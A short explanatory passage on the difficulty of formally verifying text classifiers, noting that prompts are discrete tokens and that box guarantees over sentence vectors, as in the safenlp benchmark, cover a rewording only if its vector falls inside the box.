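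Even the binary search is harder to define for text, because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens and there is no continuous line of prompts between a safe one and an unsafe one. A verifier can work with the vectors that represent the text, as in the safenlp benchmark, where a small network classifies sentences from 30 numbers each. But most points between two such vectors don't correspond to any sentence, and a guarantee for a box of vectors covers a rewording only if the rewording's vector falls inside the box.
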